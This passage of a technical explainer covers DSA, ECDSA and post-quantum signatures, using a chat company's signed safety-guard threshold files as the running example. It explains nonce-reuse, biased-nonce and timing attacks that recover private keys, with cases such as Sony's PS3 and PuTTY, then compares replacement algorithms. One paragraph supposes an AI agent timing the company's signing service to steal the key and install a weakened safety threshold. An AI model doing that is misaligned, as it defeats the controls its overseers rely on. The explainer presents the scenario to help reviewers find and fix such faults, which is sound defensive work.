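Since v = r, the servers install the file. If the team had picked k = 10, r would have been 6 and s would have been 0, so the team would have had to pick another k.

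Now suppose an insider changes the threshold in the file to 1.7, and the altered file hashes to 3. The signature is still (7, 6), so w and u2 stay the same, but u1 becomes 3 × 2 = 6. The server computes v = (2 × 6 mod 23) mod 11 = 12 mod 11 = 1. It rejects the file because v does not equal 7.

With numbers this small, the insider could easily get past the check. The server works modulo 11, so a hash value of 13 gives the same u1 as a hash value of 2, and about 1 in 11 altered files would pass with the old signature. The insider could keep adding spaces to the file with the 1.7 threshold until one version passed. With a 256-bit q and a good hash function, this would take around 2^256 attempts.

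### Why p needs hundreds of digits

An attacker could find the toy private key x by trying all ten possible values, or by using a shortcut. The public numbers are g = 4 = 2² and y = 8 = 2³, so the equation 4^x = 8 becomes 2^(2x) = 2³. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, so 2x must leave remainder 3 when divided by 11, which gives x = 7.

The general form of this shortcut is called index calculus. The attacker first works out the discrete logarithms of many small primes, then multiplies y by random powers of g until the result factors into those primes. Adding up the logarithms of the factors and subtracting the exponent used for g gives x. Index calculus works because the numbers modulo p are ordinary integers, many of which have only small prime factors.

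DSA therefore has to withstand attacks in two groups, or sets of numbers closed under multiplication. The smaller group contains only the q powers of g, and a q of 256 bits, or about 77 digits, is enough to make the square-root method impractical there. Index calculus works in the larger group of all numbers from 1 to p − 1. The number of steps it needs grows much more slowly as p gets longer, so p needs many more digits than q. In the third approved pair, p is weaker than q, because NIST rates a 2,048-bit p at about 112 bits of strength, while the square-root attack on q would take 2^128 steps.

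Most of the computation in index calculus depends on p and not on y. If many companies use the same p, an attacker who has done that work once can break each of their keys with little extra computation.

### The hash, the nonce and the stored parameters

Even if discrete logarithms are hard, DSA would be insecure without a good hash function. Anyone can make a valid signature for some hash value without knowing x. The attacker picks two numbers a and b from 1 to q − 1 and computes

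r = (g^a · y^b mod p) mod q, s = r·b⁻¹ mod q and H = a·s mod q.

When a server checks this signature, u1 equals a and u2 equals b, so v equals r. In the toy example, a = b = 1 gives r = 9, s = 9 and H = 9, and the signature passes. But the attacker can't control the value of H and still needs a file with that hash. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find one.

The nonce must stay as secret as the private key. Anyone who learns the k behind a single signature can rearrange the signing equation to get

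x = (sk − H)·r⁻¹ mod q.

With the toy signature, this is (6 × 3 − 2) × 8 mod 11 = 7. Using the same k for two different updates also reveals x. A signer can save time by computing k, k⁻¹ and r before the update exists, but NIST requires the signer to protect these stored values in the same way as the private key.

The company must also protect the copies of p, q and g on its servers from tampering. Suppose an attacker changes g to 1 on a server but leaves the public key alone. Then g^u1 is always 1, so the hash no longer affects the result. In the toy example, the signature (8, 8) would pass for every file, and the attacker could compute it from the public key alone.

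### What cryptographers have proved about DSA

Cryptographers have tried to prove that forging a DSA signature is as hard as finding a discrete logarithm. How much they can prove depends on how DSA differs from the two earlier schemes it is based on.

ElGamal's scheme, published in 1985, used r = g^k mod p and s = k⁻¹(H − xr) mod (p − 1). Both numbers could be as long as p, so a 1,024-bit p gave a 2,048-bit signature. Schnorr shortened signatures by working in a small group of q powers of g. DSA uses Schnorr's small group and ElGamal's equation for s, with the minus sign changed to a plus. It also reduces r modulo q, so with the same p and a 160-bit q, a signature is 320 bits.

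But DSA leaves out a useful feature of Schnorr's scheme, in which the signer hashes g^k together with the message. If e is this hash, then s = k + xe mod q. Pointcheval and Stern (1996) proved the security of a version of ElGamal's scheme that hashes r along with the message, treating the hash as a random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

The idea is easiest to see with Schnorr's equation. Suppose a program can forge signatures. Run it until it asks for the hash of g^k and its message, and give it a random answer e1. Then rewind it to that moment and give it a different answer, e2. If both runs produce forgeries, s1 = k + x·e1 and s2 = k + x·e2, so

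x = (s1 − s2)/(e1 − e2) mod q.

Anyone with such a forging program could therefore compute discrete logarithms, so no such program exists if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The argument fails for DSA because DSA hashes only the message. The forger can choose k after learning the hash, so the two runs may use different values of k.

In *On the Provable Security of (EC)DSA Signatures* (2016), Fersch, Kiltz and Poettering gave a security proof for DSA and ECDSA as people actually use them, but it needs a stranger idealisation. The proof has to supply the forging program with sample signatures without using x. One can try to make these by picking a and b, as in the forgery described earlier, and computing R = g^a · y^b mod p. This gives a valid signature on a file with hash H only if R mod q happens to equal bH/a mod q. The proof therefore treats the step "mod q" as partly random and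 chooses its result to fit. In reality nobody can choose the result, because it is fixed by the input, just as 18 mod 11 is always 7.

Hartmann and Kiltz (2023), in *Limits in the Provable Security of ECDSA Signatures*, found that a better proof could not avoid this, at least with the methods cryptographers normally use and if a stronger relative of the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Their result does not provide a way to forge signatures, and a better proof might still be possible if their assumption is false. In 2005, Paillier and Vergnaud had found evidence that even Schnorr's scheme has no proof that forging is as hard as computing discrete logarithms if the hash is not idealised either.

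*On the One-Per-Message Unforgeability of (EC)DSA and its Variants* (Fersch, Kiltz and Poettering, 2017) later narrowed the gap by considering an attacker who sees at most one signature on each file. Seeing these signatures does not significantly help the attacker, provided that the hash behaves like a random function. The proof needs the limit of one signature because it chooses the hash of each file to fit a signature, which it can do only once per file. Some signers meet this condition because they compute k from the private key and the file, and so always produce the same signature for the same file. The result still assumes that an attacker who has only the public key cannot forge a signature.

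The practical evidence that DSA is secure is stronger than the proofs. Cryptographers have studied it since 1991, and nobody has published an easier way to forge signatures than finding a discrete logarithm or breaking the hash, provided the signer makes signatures properly.

### The same equations on an elliptic curve

ECDSA replaces the powers of g with points on a curve. Each point is a pair of numbers (X, Y) that satisfies Y² = X³ + cX + d modulo a prime, for fixed c and d, and one extra point acts as zero. A line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and changing the sign of that point's Y gives the sum of the first two. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) writes [m]P for the sum of m copies of P. The signer has a private number x and publishes the point K = [x]G, where G is a fixed point whose multiples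 repeat after q steps. To sign, the signer computes [k]G, takes its X coordinate modulo q as r, and computes s = k⁻¹(H + xr) mod q as before. The server computes w, u1 and u2 as before, adds [u1]G and [u2]K, and accepts if the X coordinate of the result, modulo q, equals r. As before, genuine signatures pass because [u1]G + [u2]K = [u1 + x·u2]G = [k]G.

Points on a curve do not factor into small primes as integers do, so ordinary index calculus does not work on well-chosen curves. Designers therefore chose curve sizes to resist the square-root attack. A 256-bit curve was meant to be as secure as DSA with a 3,072-bit p, while using a much shorter public key and a signature of the same length.

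New results cast doubt on that comparison. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a reader's news item on the Czech site Root.cz, researchers in Bochum published a faster algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in October 2026. On a curve over b-bit numbers, it takes about 2^(C·b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps, for some constant C. With b = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 152C, so the algorithm beats the square-root attack only if C is below about 0.84. The researchers give no step count for 256-bit curves.

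In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that a British official had confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms in current use but would not name them. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) relays an unconfirmed rumour that a new attack cuts the strength of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. A 256-bit curve would then have a strength of about 85 bits, and Cook estimates that breaking one key might cost around $100 million in energy. Signers could restore 128-bit strength by using the same equations with a 384-bit curve.

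## How repeated or biased random numbers reveal a DSA key

If a signer chooses the nonce k badly, anyone with a laptop can work out the private key from published signatures, whereas the rumoured attack on elliptic curves would probably take far more computing power. Attackers have recovered ECDSA keys this way several times, including one used to sign the software for a games console.

### Two signatures with the same nonce

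Suppose a signer uses the same k for two updates with hashes H1 and H2. The number r depends only on k, so both signatures contain the same r. The signing equation then gives

s1·k = H1 + xr (mod q) and s2·k = H2 + xr (mod q).

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key x and leaves

k = (H1 − H2)/(s1 − s2) mod q,

where dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse modulo q. Once the attacker knows k, either signature gives x, as it does whenever a nonce leaks.

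In the toy example, the safety team signed its 0.65 threshold file (hash 2) with x = 7 and k = 3, and got the signature (7, 6). Suppose it later signs a new rule file with hash 9 and uses k = 3 again. Then s = 4 × (9 + 7 × 7) mod 11 = 1, so the second signature is (7, 1). Anyone who has both signed files can compute k = (2 − 9)/(6 − 1) = 4/5 = 4 × 9 = 3 (mod 11), and then get x = 7 from the first signature as before.

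The file containing the 1.7 threshold has hash 3, and the attacker can now sign it. With k = 2, the signature is (5, 8), and all 1,000 servers accept it. Full-size numbers require the same few steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

Two published updates signed with the same nonce can therefore let anyone sign new ones. Keeping the private key offline or in a hardware security module doesn't prevent this if the device repeats a nonce, because the attacker doesn't need access to the device. The servers don't detect the problem, because both signatures are valid. Every server receives the updates with their signatures, so an attacker can get what the attack requires by capturing any one server.

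Requiring several people to sign is a good defence only if their nonces are independent. *Chain Reactions* (Madhwal, Seoev and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when two different keys sign with the same k. An attacker who already has one of the keys can compute k from that person's signature, then use k to compute the other key from the other signature. If the two signers share two nonces, the attacker doesn't need to have either key already, because the four signatures give four equations in four unknowns (two keys and two nonces). Two members of a safety team could share nonces if somebody set up their signing machines by copying one virtual machine, including the state of its random number generator.

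Madhwal and colleagues found such collisions among automated traders on the Polygon blockchain, who have 250 milliseconds to submit a bid. They think the traders reused nonces to save time, which is plausible, but they infer this motive from the time limit. They do not say how many accounts were affected.

Two signatures can reveal the key even when their nonces differ. Gilchrist, Buchanan and Finlow-Bates (2025), in *Breaking ECDSA with Two Affinely Related Nonces*, show that this works if the first nonce is k and the second is a·k + b for known a and b, as when a signer adds 1 to k each time. The attacker again has two equations in two unknowns, k and the private key x.

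### Why a few known bits are enough

An attacker who knows only part of each nonce can still recover the key. When a server checks a signature, it computes two numbers, u1 and u2, that satisfy

k = u1 + x·u2 (mod q).

Anyone can compute u1 and u2 from public information. The hidden number problem is to find x from many equations like this when k is only partly known.

Suppose a faulty generator in the toy example only produces a k of 1, 2 or 3. For the signature (7, 6), u1 = 4 and u2 = 3, so k = 4 + 3x. Of the ten possible private keys, only 3, 7 and 10 give a k of 1, 2 or 3. The team then signs the file with hash 9 using k = 1, which gives the signature (4, 4) and the equation k = 5 + x. Here x = 3 would give k = 8 and x = 10 would give k = 4, so only x = 7 fits both signatures.

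The same counting works for full-size keys. If the first nine bits of every nonce are zero, a wrong x has a 1 in 2^9 chance of passing the test for one signature, and a 1 in 2^522 chance of passing it for all of 58 signatures. A 521-bit curve has about 2^521 possible private keys, so the right one is probably the only one left.

The attacker can't try 2^521 keys one by one, so they use a lattice, a regular grid of points. They build the grid from q and the u2 values, with roughly one dimension per signature, so that every possible x has its own points. They use the u1 values to set a target position. The right x has a point that differs from the target only by the nonces, so if the nonces are unusually small, that point is unusually close. The attacker then uses lattice reduction to describe the same grid with shorter steps that are closer to right angles, which makes it much easier to find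 a point near the target.

An attacker who learns less about each nonce needs more signatures to recover the key. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) reports that 32 to 64 signatures are enough on common 256-bit curves if the attacker knows a few leading bits. It also describes an attack that only sometimes revealed the first bit and needed between 2^29 and 2^35 signatures. A safety team will not sign 2^29 updates, which is about half a billion, but Petrie's off-switch needs thousands of signatures each time it licenses a chip, so an authority licensing many chips could pass that number.

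The attack doesn't take rare expertise. *DSA Nonce Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers it as a standard type of puzzle in hacking competitions.

### Repeated nonces at Sony and on Android

Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA so that the console would run only code Sony had approved. On 29 December 2010, bushing, marcan and colleagues from the hacker group fail0verflow showed how to calculate the private key in their talk *Console Hacking 2010*. Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues explain in *Minerva* that Sony had signed its programs using one fixed value of k, so anyone could calculate the key from any two of them.

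On the day of the talk, Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010) reported that the key could let PS3 owners sign their own code. Four days later, the hacker George Hotz published the console's root key. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that anyone could use it to make code appear to be signed by Sony. Sony had sold over 35 million of the consoles by then.

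In the Android case, the fault was in the operating system. Bitcoin wallets sign payments with ECDSA, and the blockchain makes every signature public, so thieves can search it for repeated values of r. On 11 August, Bitcoin.org warned in *Android Security Vulnerability* (2013) that wallets created by any Android app were open to theft. Three days later, Google's security team explained in the Android Developers Blog's *Some SecureRandom Thoughts* (2013) that Android had not properly initialised its random number generator, so apps could get weak numbers for making both keys and signatures.

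The known theft was small, about $5,720 according to SiliconANGLE's *Android Crypto PRNG Flaw Aided Bitcoin Thieves, Google Releases Patch* (2013). But Symantec (2013) counted more than 320,000 apps that used the generator the same way the wallets did, though many may never have signed anything. A wallet developer who reviewed only their own code would not have found the flaw.

### Certified hardware that leaked the nonce

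Even if a signer chooses every nonce uniformly at random, the time it takes to sign can reveal part of the nonce. To compute g^k or [k]G, many programs go through k bit by bit and start at the first 1, so a nonce that begins with several zeros takes slightly less time. About one nonce in 256 begins with eight zeros. An attacker who times many signatures can pick out the fastest, assume that their nonces begin with zeros, and solve the hidden number problem.

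Jančár and colleagues found this leak in the Athena IDProtect smartcard and in five software libraries, including the one built into Java. For a 256-bit key, their attack needed about 1,200 signatures from a library and 2,100 from the card. One of the libraries, wolfSSL, leaked so little that they thought an attack was unlikely to work.

The card and its chip had both passed official security certification. The chip's certification document describes fast elliptic-curve functions that have no protection against such leaks, and warns against using them on secret data. Jančár and colleagues suspect that the card's makers used the fast functions by mistake, but could not confirm this because the card's code is secret. The software developers have fixed their libraries, but existing cards remain vulnerable because they are almost impossible to update.

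In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues reported similar leaks in Trusted Platform Modules, the components that protect keys in ordinary computers. They recovered a key from Intel's version by timing about 1,300 signatures, with less than two minutes of computation. A certified chip from STMicroelectronics required just under 40,000 signatures, but Jančár and colleagues later reduced this to about 900 with a better method. Moghimi and colleagues also recovered a server's key over a network by timing 45,000 logins.

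Intel traced its leak to an outdated copy of its own cryptographic library. Intel released a fix more than nine months after the first report, according to the disclosure dates in the *TPM-FAIL* slides.

The network attack matters for any company that runs an automated signing service. An AI agent allowed to submit files can also measure how quickly the service replies. After a few thousand harmless requests, the agent might be able to compute the private key, and it could then sign a threshold of 1.7 without using the service. A proof of unforgeability does not cover this attack, because it assumes the attacker sees the signatures but not how long they took to make.

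As a remedy, the signer can add either q or 2q to k, whichever makes every nonce the same length. This takes almost no extra work and does not change g^k. Jančár and colleagues recommend it as a second line of defence. Their first choice is formulas for adding points on the curve that work the same way for every input, though these make the addition about 1.4 times slower.

Constant-time code doesn't stop every leak. Sanjaya and Mishra measured the power supply of two small computers and recovered 20 bits of the nonce from libraries designed to take the same time for every key. Their attack requires access to the signing machine's power supply, so keeping the machine in a locked room is a reasonable defence.

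### PuTTY's 521-bit keys

PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, can prove the user's identity with an ECDSA signature. In *Switch to RFC 6979 for DSA nonce generation*, PuTTY's developer, Simon Tatham, explains that the program never used random nonces because he did not trust Windows to generate good random numbers. There was no standard alternative at the time, so PuTTY used its own method, computing the nonce k from a SHA-512 hash of the private key and the message, reduced modulo q.

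This worked well for DSA in 2001, because q had 160 bits and the hash had 512. In 2014, the developers added ECDSA and reused the code. Only the largest of the new curves, which should have been the strongest, had a dangerous bias. Its q has 521 bits, nine more than the hash, so the first nine bits of every nonce on that curve were zero.

In *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested how many signatures an attacker would need to recover the key, running 1,024 trials for each number of signatures. They recovered the key in more than half of the trials with 58 signatures and in every trial with 60. No trial took longer than 67 seconds.

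A malicious server could collect signatures from people who logged in to it. Some signatures were also public. In *CVE-2024-31497* (2024), Bäumer warns that developers may have used the same keys to sign source code changes on sites such as GitHub. A safety team that signed every edit to its rule file with such a key could have published 60 signatures within a few months. PuTTY's developers fixed the program in April 2024, but nobody can withdraw signatures already published. Bäumer therefore advised users to treat every affected key as compromised, even after installing the fix.

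### Deterministic nonces

PuTTY's approach was sound in principle, and a standard way of doing it had existed since 2013. Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, usually known as RFC 6979, describes how to compute k from the private key and the hash of the update:

1. Put the private key and the hash through HMAC, a way of making a message authentication code from a hash function.
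2. If the output has fewer bits than q, run HMAC again and join the outputs together until there are enough.
3. Keep the leftmost bits, as many as q has, and read them as a number. If it is between 1 and q − 1, use it as k.
4. Otherwise throw it away and generate another.

Step 2 prevents PuTTY's mistake. Step 4 prevents the subtler mistake of taking a number that is too large and reducing it modulo q instead of discarding it. If q is 11 and the generator produces numbers from 0 to 15, reducing them would make each number from 0 to 4 come up twice as often as each number from 5 to 10.

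With this method, two different updates almost certainly get different nonces, even if the signing machine has no source of randomness. The company can keep its existing keys, and the servers need no changes because they verify signatures the same way however the signer chose k. The company still needs good random numbers to create a private key. NIST approved the deterministic version of ECDSA in 2023.

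The method is also much easier to test. Pornin points out that automatic tests cannot reliably show whether a program's random numbers are good enough. A deterministic signer should always produce the same signature for the same key, file and hash function, so Pornin published examples that developers can check their results against. In a comment in Debian's *rfc6979.c*, PuTTY's developers say they could have made a smaller fix, but chose RFC 6979 because it comes with such examples.

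EdDSA, a relative of Schnorr's scheme that uses a different type of curve, has deterministic nonces by definition. In its most common version, Ed25519, the nonce comes from a 512-bit hash, about twice as long as necessary. If the program uses this long number without reducing it, the leading bits reveal almost nothing about k modulo q, which blocks the timing attack. Bäumer and colleagues found that Ed25519 made up 48% of the login keys on GitHub in January 2025, compared with less than 1% for ECDSA. Switching to EdDSA, unlike switching to RFC 6979, would require the company to issue new keys and change the checking code on its servers.

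### Induced faults and hedged signing

Deterministic signing is vulnerable to attackers who can disturb the computation. Suppose the safety team signs the toy file with hash 2 twice, and the signing program computes k = 3 both times. During the second run, after the program has computed k, an attacker causes an error that changes the stored hash from 2 to 9. The two signatures are (7, 6) and (7, 1), the same pair that revealed the private key earlier. With random nonces, the two signatures would almost certainly have used different values of k, and the attacker could not have found the key this way.

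With real hashes, the attacker might not know how the error changed the hash. But if it flipped one bit of a 256-bit hash, there are only 256 possibilities, and the attacker can compute x for each one and check it against the public key.

Such attacks usually involve physical access to the device, but *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa, 2025) cites two exceptions. RowHammer flips bits in memory that the attacker has no permission to use, and Plundervolt causes errors by changing the processor's voltage from software, which requires administrator rights. Repeated signing also helps an attacker who measures timing or power, because they can average many noisy measurements of the same nonce.

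Preuß Mattsson and colleagues recommend hedged signing where these attacks are a concern. The signer computes k from the private key, the hash and a fresh random number Z. If the generator works, signing the same file twice gives different values of k. If it fails and Z repeats, signing is no less secure than with RFC 6979. Hedging adds little computation, and servers can check the signatures as before. ML-DSA, one of NIST's new quantum-resistant schemes, uses hedged signing by default.

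Hedging does not necessarily stop an attacker who can make the processor skip an instruction. The proposal is also unfinished. Its draft for the research arm of the IETF expired in September 2025 with the section for test examples still empty.

The signer can catch many faults more simply by verifying each signature before releasing it. The signature (7, 1) fails this check because the file's real hash is 2. The team could also have two independently written programs sign each update using RFC 6979, and release the signature only if the results are identical. This would expose a sabotaged program that chooses nonces its author can predict. Such a program is otherwise very hard to notice, since its signatures are all valid and r never repeats. With hedged signing, the comparison works only if both programs receive the same Z.

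I expect the benefits of this comparison to outweigh the risk of induced faults for a machine that only signs and is kept in a locked room. Hedging makes more sense for a small device that an attacker could hold, or for a server that shares its hardware with other programs.

### How a reviewer can find the fault

The quickest test is to collect every signature the company has published and look for repeated values of r. As *ECDSA Cracking Methods* (2025) explains, two signatures from one key with the same r show that the signer reused a nonce. The search should cover all of the company's keys together, because collisions can also occur between keys, as Madhwal and colleagues describe. A repeated r is dangerous only when s differs. A deterministic signer that signs the same file twice will produce the same r and s, which is harmless.

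This search would have exposed Sony's mistake from two signatures, but it would have missed PuTTY's, because PuTTY's nonces were all different. The reviewer therefore also has to ask how the program generates k:

- Does it use RFC 6979, EdDSA, a hedged method or a random number generator?
- If it uses a generator, who supplies it, and what happens if a signing machine is copied or restarted?
- Is the generator's output at least as long as q, and does the program discard numbers that are too large?
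- Does the program reproduce Pornin's published examples?

The reviewer can also have the program sign some files with a test key. Knowing the private key x, they can compute each nonce from k = u1 + x·u2 and look for patterns. Ten signatures from PuTTY's 521-bit curve would have been enough to reveal the bias, because the chance of ten unbiased nonces all beginning with nine zero bits is 1 in 2^90. The reviewer would find the leak in the Athena card by timing the signatures and comparing the times with the lengths of the nonces. Jančár and colleagues have published a free tool for testing cards and libraries.

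If a test shows that a live key has signed with repeated or heavily biased nonces, the company has to replace the key as well as the program. Until the servers stop accepting the old public key, anyone who kept enough old signatures can compute the private key and sign a new update.

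## Choosing a signature algorithm at the end of 2026

A company that has to replace an exposed key can change its algorithm at the same time. At the end of 2026, the chat company should sign its guard models, rule files and thresholds with ML-DSA, the general-purpose quantum-resistant scheme that NIST standardised in 2024. If it writes a public key into read-only memory, where nobody can change it, the key should belong to a scheme built only from hash functions. SLH-DSA is the easiest of these to use safely. LMS and XMSS have shorter signatures but need a signing device that never loses track of which one-time keys it has used. DSA is a poor choice for either purpose.

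### Why not DSA

NIST ended its approval of DSA for new signatures in February 2023 with the FIPS 186-5 standard. NIST's announcement (2023) lists RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA as the approved methods.

NIST's *Draft FIPS 186-5, Digital Signature Standard* (2019) proposed dropping DSA for new signatures because industry had increasingly adopted ECDSA. Nobody had broken DSA, but ECDSA's public keys were shorter, at 64 bytes instead of 384 for the same rated strength, so signers had little reason to stay with DSA.

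OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, turned DSA keys off by default in 2015 and removed the code in version 10.0, in April 2025. Its developers had a stronger reason than NIST did, because the login protocol allows DSA only with a 160-bit q and SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have found two different files with the same hash.

NIST allows DSA to be kept for checking old signatures, but this is risky because a DSA signature contains no trustworthy date. If the company's servers accept DSA to check a rule file from 2020, they will also accept a file that somebody signs today with the old private key and labels "2020". The company could instead check its old files once, list their hashes, sign the list with a new algorithm and then remove DSA from the servers.

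### The alternatives compared

Sizes in the table are in bytes. The last column applies to devices that must use the same algorithm for as long as they run.

| Algorithm | What its security rests on | Public key | Signature | Must the signer keep count? | Suitable if the device can never change algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072-bit | Factoring | 384 | 384 | No | No |
| ECDSA, 384-bit curve | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithms | 96 | 96 | No | No |
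| EdDSA (Ed25519) | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithms | 32 | 64 | No | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 | No | Only as a second choice |
| ML-DSA-65 | Structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 | No | Only as a second choice |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | No | Only as a second choice |
| SLH-DSA | A hash function | 32 to 64 | 7,856 to 49,856 | No | Yes |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures | A hash function | 56 | 1,452 | Yes | Yes |
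| XMSS, 1,024 signatures | A hash function | 68 | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |

The ML-DSA sizes here are from the final standard, FIPS 204. Some older documents give 3,293 and 4,595 bytes for the two longer signatures, but those are the sizes for Dilithium, the scheme from which NIST derived ML-DSA.

For the chat company, these sizes hardly matter. An ML-DSA-87 signature is over 1,500 times as long as the three-character threshold, but sending it to all 1,000 servers takes less than 5 megabytes in total. Size matters more in Petrie's off-switch design. Licensing 10,000 circuits on one chip takes about 640 kilobytes of signatures with ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, but 24 megabytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA.

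The algorithms in the first three rows fail in the last column because a large quantum computer could break them with Shor's algorithm. No such computer exists yet. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once one does, but recording signatures gives no such advantage. The draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system that checks identities is secure as long as its algorithm is secure at the time of the check.

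A root key in read-only memory is different because the device checks signatures against it at every start, perhaps for ten or fifteen years. If such a device might still be running when quantum computers can break the older schemes, Moody and colleagues therefore want it to require quantum-resistant signatures from the day it leaves the factory.

### How ML-DSA works

ML-DSA resembles Schnorr's scheme, in which the signer computes s = k + xe from a nonce k, a private key x and a hash e. ML-DSA replaces most of these numbers with lists of polynomials. In outline:

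1. The signer picks two secret lists, s1 and s2, with small coefficients, and publishes a random table A together with t = A·s1 + s2. Without s2, anyone could find s1 by ordinary algebra. The small errors that s2 adds turn this into a hard lattice problem.
2. To sign, the signer picks a fresh secret list y and computes w = A·y.
3. The signer hashes the message together with the leading digits of w to get c, then computes z = y + c·s1. The signature is essentially c and z.
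4. If z has a coefficient large enough to give away something about s1, the signer discards it and starts again with a new y. A few other checks can also force a restart.
5. The server computes A·z − c·t, which equals w − c·s2. Because c·s2 is small, the leading digits match those of w. The server hashes them with the message and accepts if the result is c.

The signer hashes w along with the message, a step from Schnorr's scheme that DSA left out. However, reusing y is as dangerous as reusing a DSA nonce, because subtracting one z from the other would leave (c1 − c2)·s1, from which an attacker could usually compute s1.

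The word "structured" refers to the polynomials. Their regular pattern makes the keys much shorter than a table of unrelated numbers would, but it might also help an attacker.

### Signatures made from hashes

Hash-based schemes work because anyone can hash a number repeatedly, but nobody can feasibly undo a hash. Suppose the hash of an update were a single digit from 0 to 9. The signer picks two secret numbers, a and b, hashes each nine times and publishes the two results. To sign the digit d, the signer reveals a hashed d times and b hashed 9 − d times. The server hashes the first value another 9 − d times and the second another d times, then checks that the results match the published ones.

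Suppose the safety team signs a file with digit 3, revealing *a* hashed three times and *b* hashed six times. An attacker wants to sign the 1.7 threshold, which has digit 7. They can hash *a* four more times, but they also need *b* hashed only twice, and they can't undo the other four hashes. The forgery fails because increasing the number of hashes for one value always decreases the number required for the other.

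If the team then uses the same two secrets to sign digit 8, it reveals b hashed once. The attacker now has a hashed three times and b hashed once, which is enough to sign any digit from 3 to 8, including 7. LMS and XMSS work the same way with many more digits, so reusing a key lets an attacker forge signatures there too. In a common version of LMS, an attacker with two signatures from the same one-time key can typically forge a third after trying roughly 2^35 hashes, which takes one computer a few hours.

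To sign more than one update, the signer prepares a large set of one-time keys, for example 1,024. The signer hashes their public halves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on for ten levels until a single hash is left. That hash is the main part of the LMS public key. Each signature has to include:

- 34 partly hashed secrets of 32 bytes each, which sign the digits of the hash and a checksum
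- ten neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, which let the server recompute the top of the tree
- a 32-byte random value and 12 bytes of labels, including the number of the one-time key

This adds up to the 1,452 bytes in the table.

The signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. A company could lose track by restoring a signing machine from a backup, copying a virtual machine or giving two machines the same key. A power cut between releasing a signature and saving the new count would also do this, so the device should save the count first. NIST requires LMS and XMSS keys to stay inside hardware that never exports them. This prevents anyone from restoring an old copy, but if the hardware breaks, the key is lost. Moody and colleagues say the schemes are not intended for general use because the signer has to keep count.

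SLH-DSA avoids the problem by having so many keys that the signer can pick one at random. The keys that sign messages also remain secure if they are reused a few times. One key pair can make up to 2^64 signatures, but even the shortest SLH-DSA signature is more than five times as long as one from LMS.

These schemes suit firmware well. A manufacturer that releases an update every month for ten years needs only 120 of the 1,024 one-time keys, and a signature of several kilobytes adds little to the size of a firmware file. The checking code is mostly a hash function, which the device needs anyway. Hash-based signatures also add no new mathematical risk if they use the same hash function as the rest of the system, because an attacker who could find two files with the same hash could defeat any scheme in the table that signs that hash.

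### What the attacks of 2026 mean for signatures

In September 2026 the record for factoring an RSA challenge number rose from 829 bits, set in 2020, to 862 bits and then to 896. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition and Stephen Weis of Anthropic used AI agents to adapt existing software to graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines. The gain came from better engineering and cheap computing power rather than new mathematics.

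The work needed to factor N with the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. A 3,072-bit key takes about 10^17 times as much work as an 896-bit one, so the record is no threat to RSA at the recommended size.

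It is bad news for old DSA keys, though, because index calculus finds discrete logarithms modulo p with a similar amount of computation, and the oldest DSA keys use a p of 1,024 bits or fewer. A device that still accepts signatures from such a key needs replacing or isolating soon.

HAWK, a signature scheme that never came into use, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

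Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 leaves 2^64 steps, which a wealthy attacker can carry out. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from ML-DSA, so the attack is little direct evidence about ML-DSA's security. It is a good reason not to build a new scheme into hardware after only two years of review, however compact its signatures.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices that bear more closely on ML-DSA. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but more slowly than exponential time. For example, when n is 1,024, the quasi-polynomial n^(log2 n) is 2^100, whereas the exponential 2^n is 2^1024. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical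 consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant schemes. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

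I would still choose ML-DSA for the company's everyday updates, because the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has, and even with one it would not break the standard. But the panel's expectation is a reason to use the largest version, ML-DSA-87, and to prefer hash-based signatures for a key that nobody can replace.

### The undisclosed discovery

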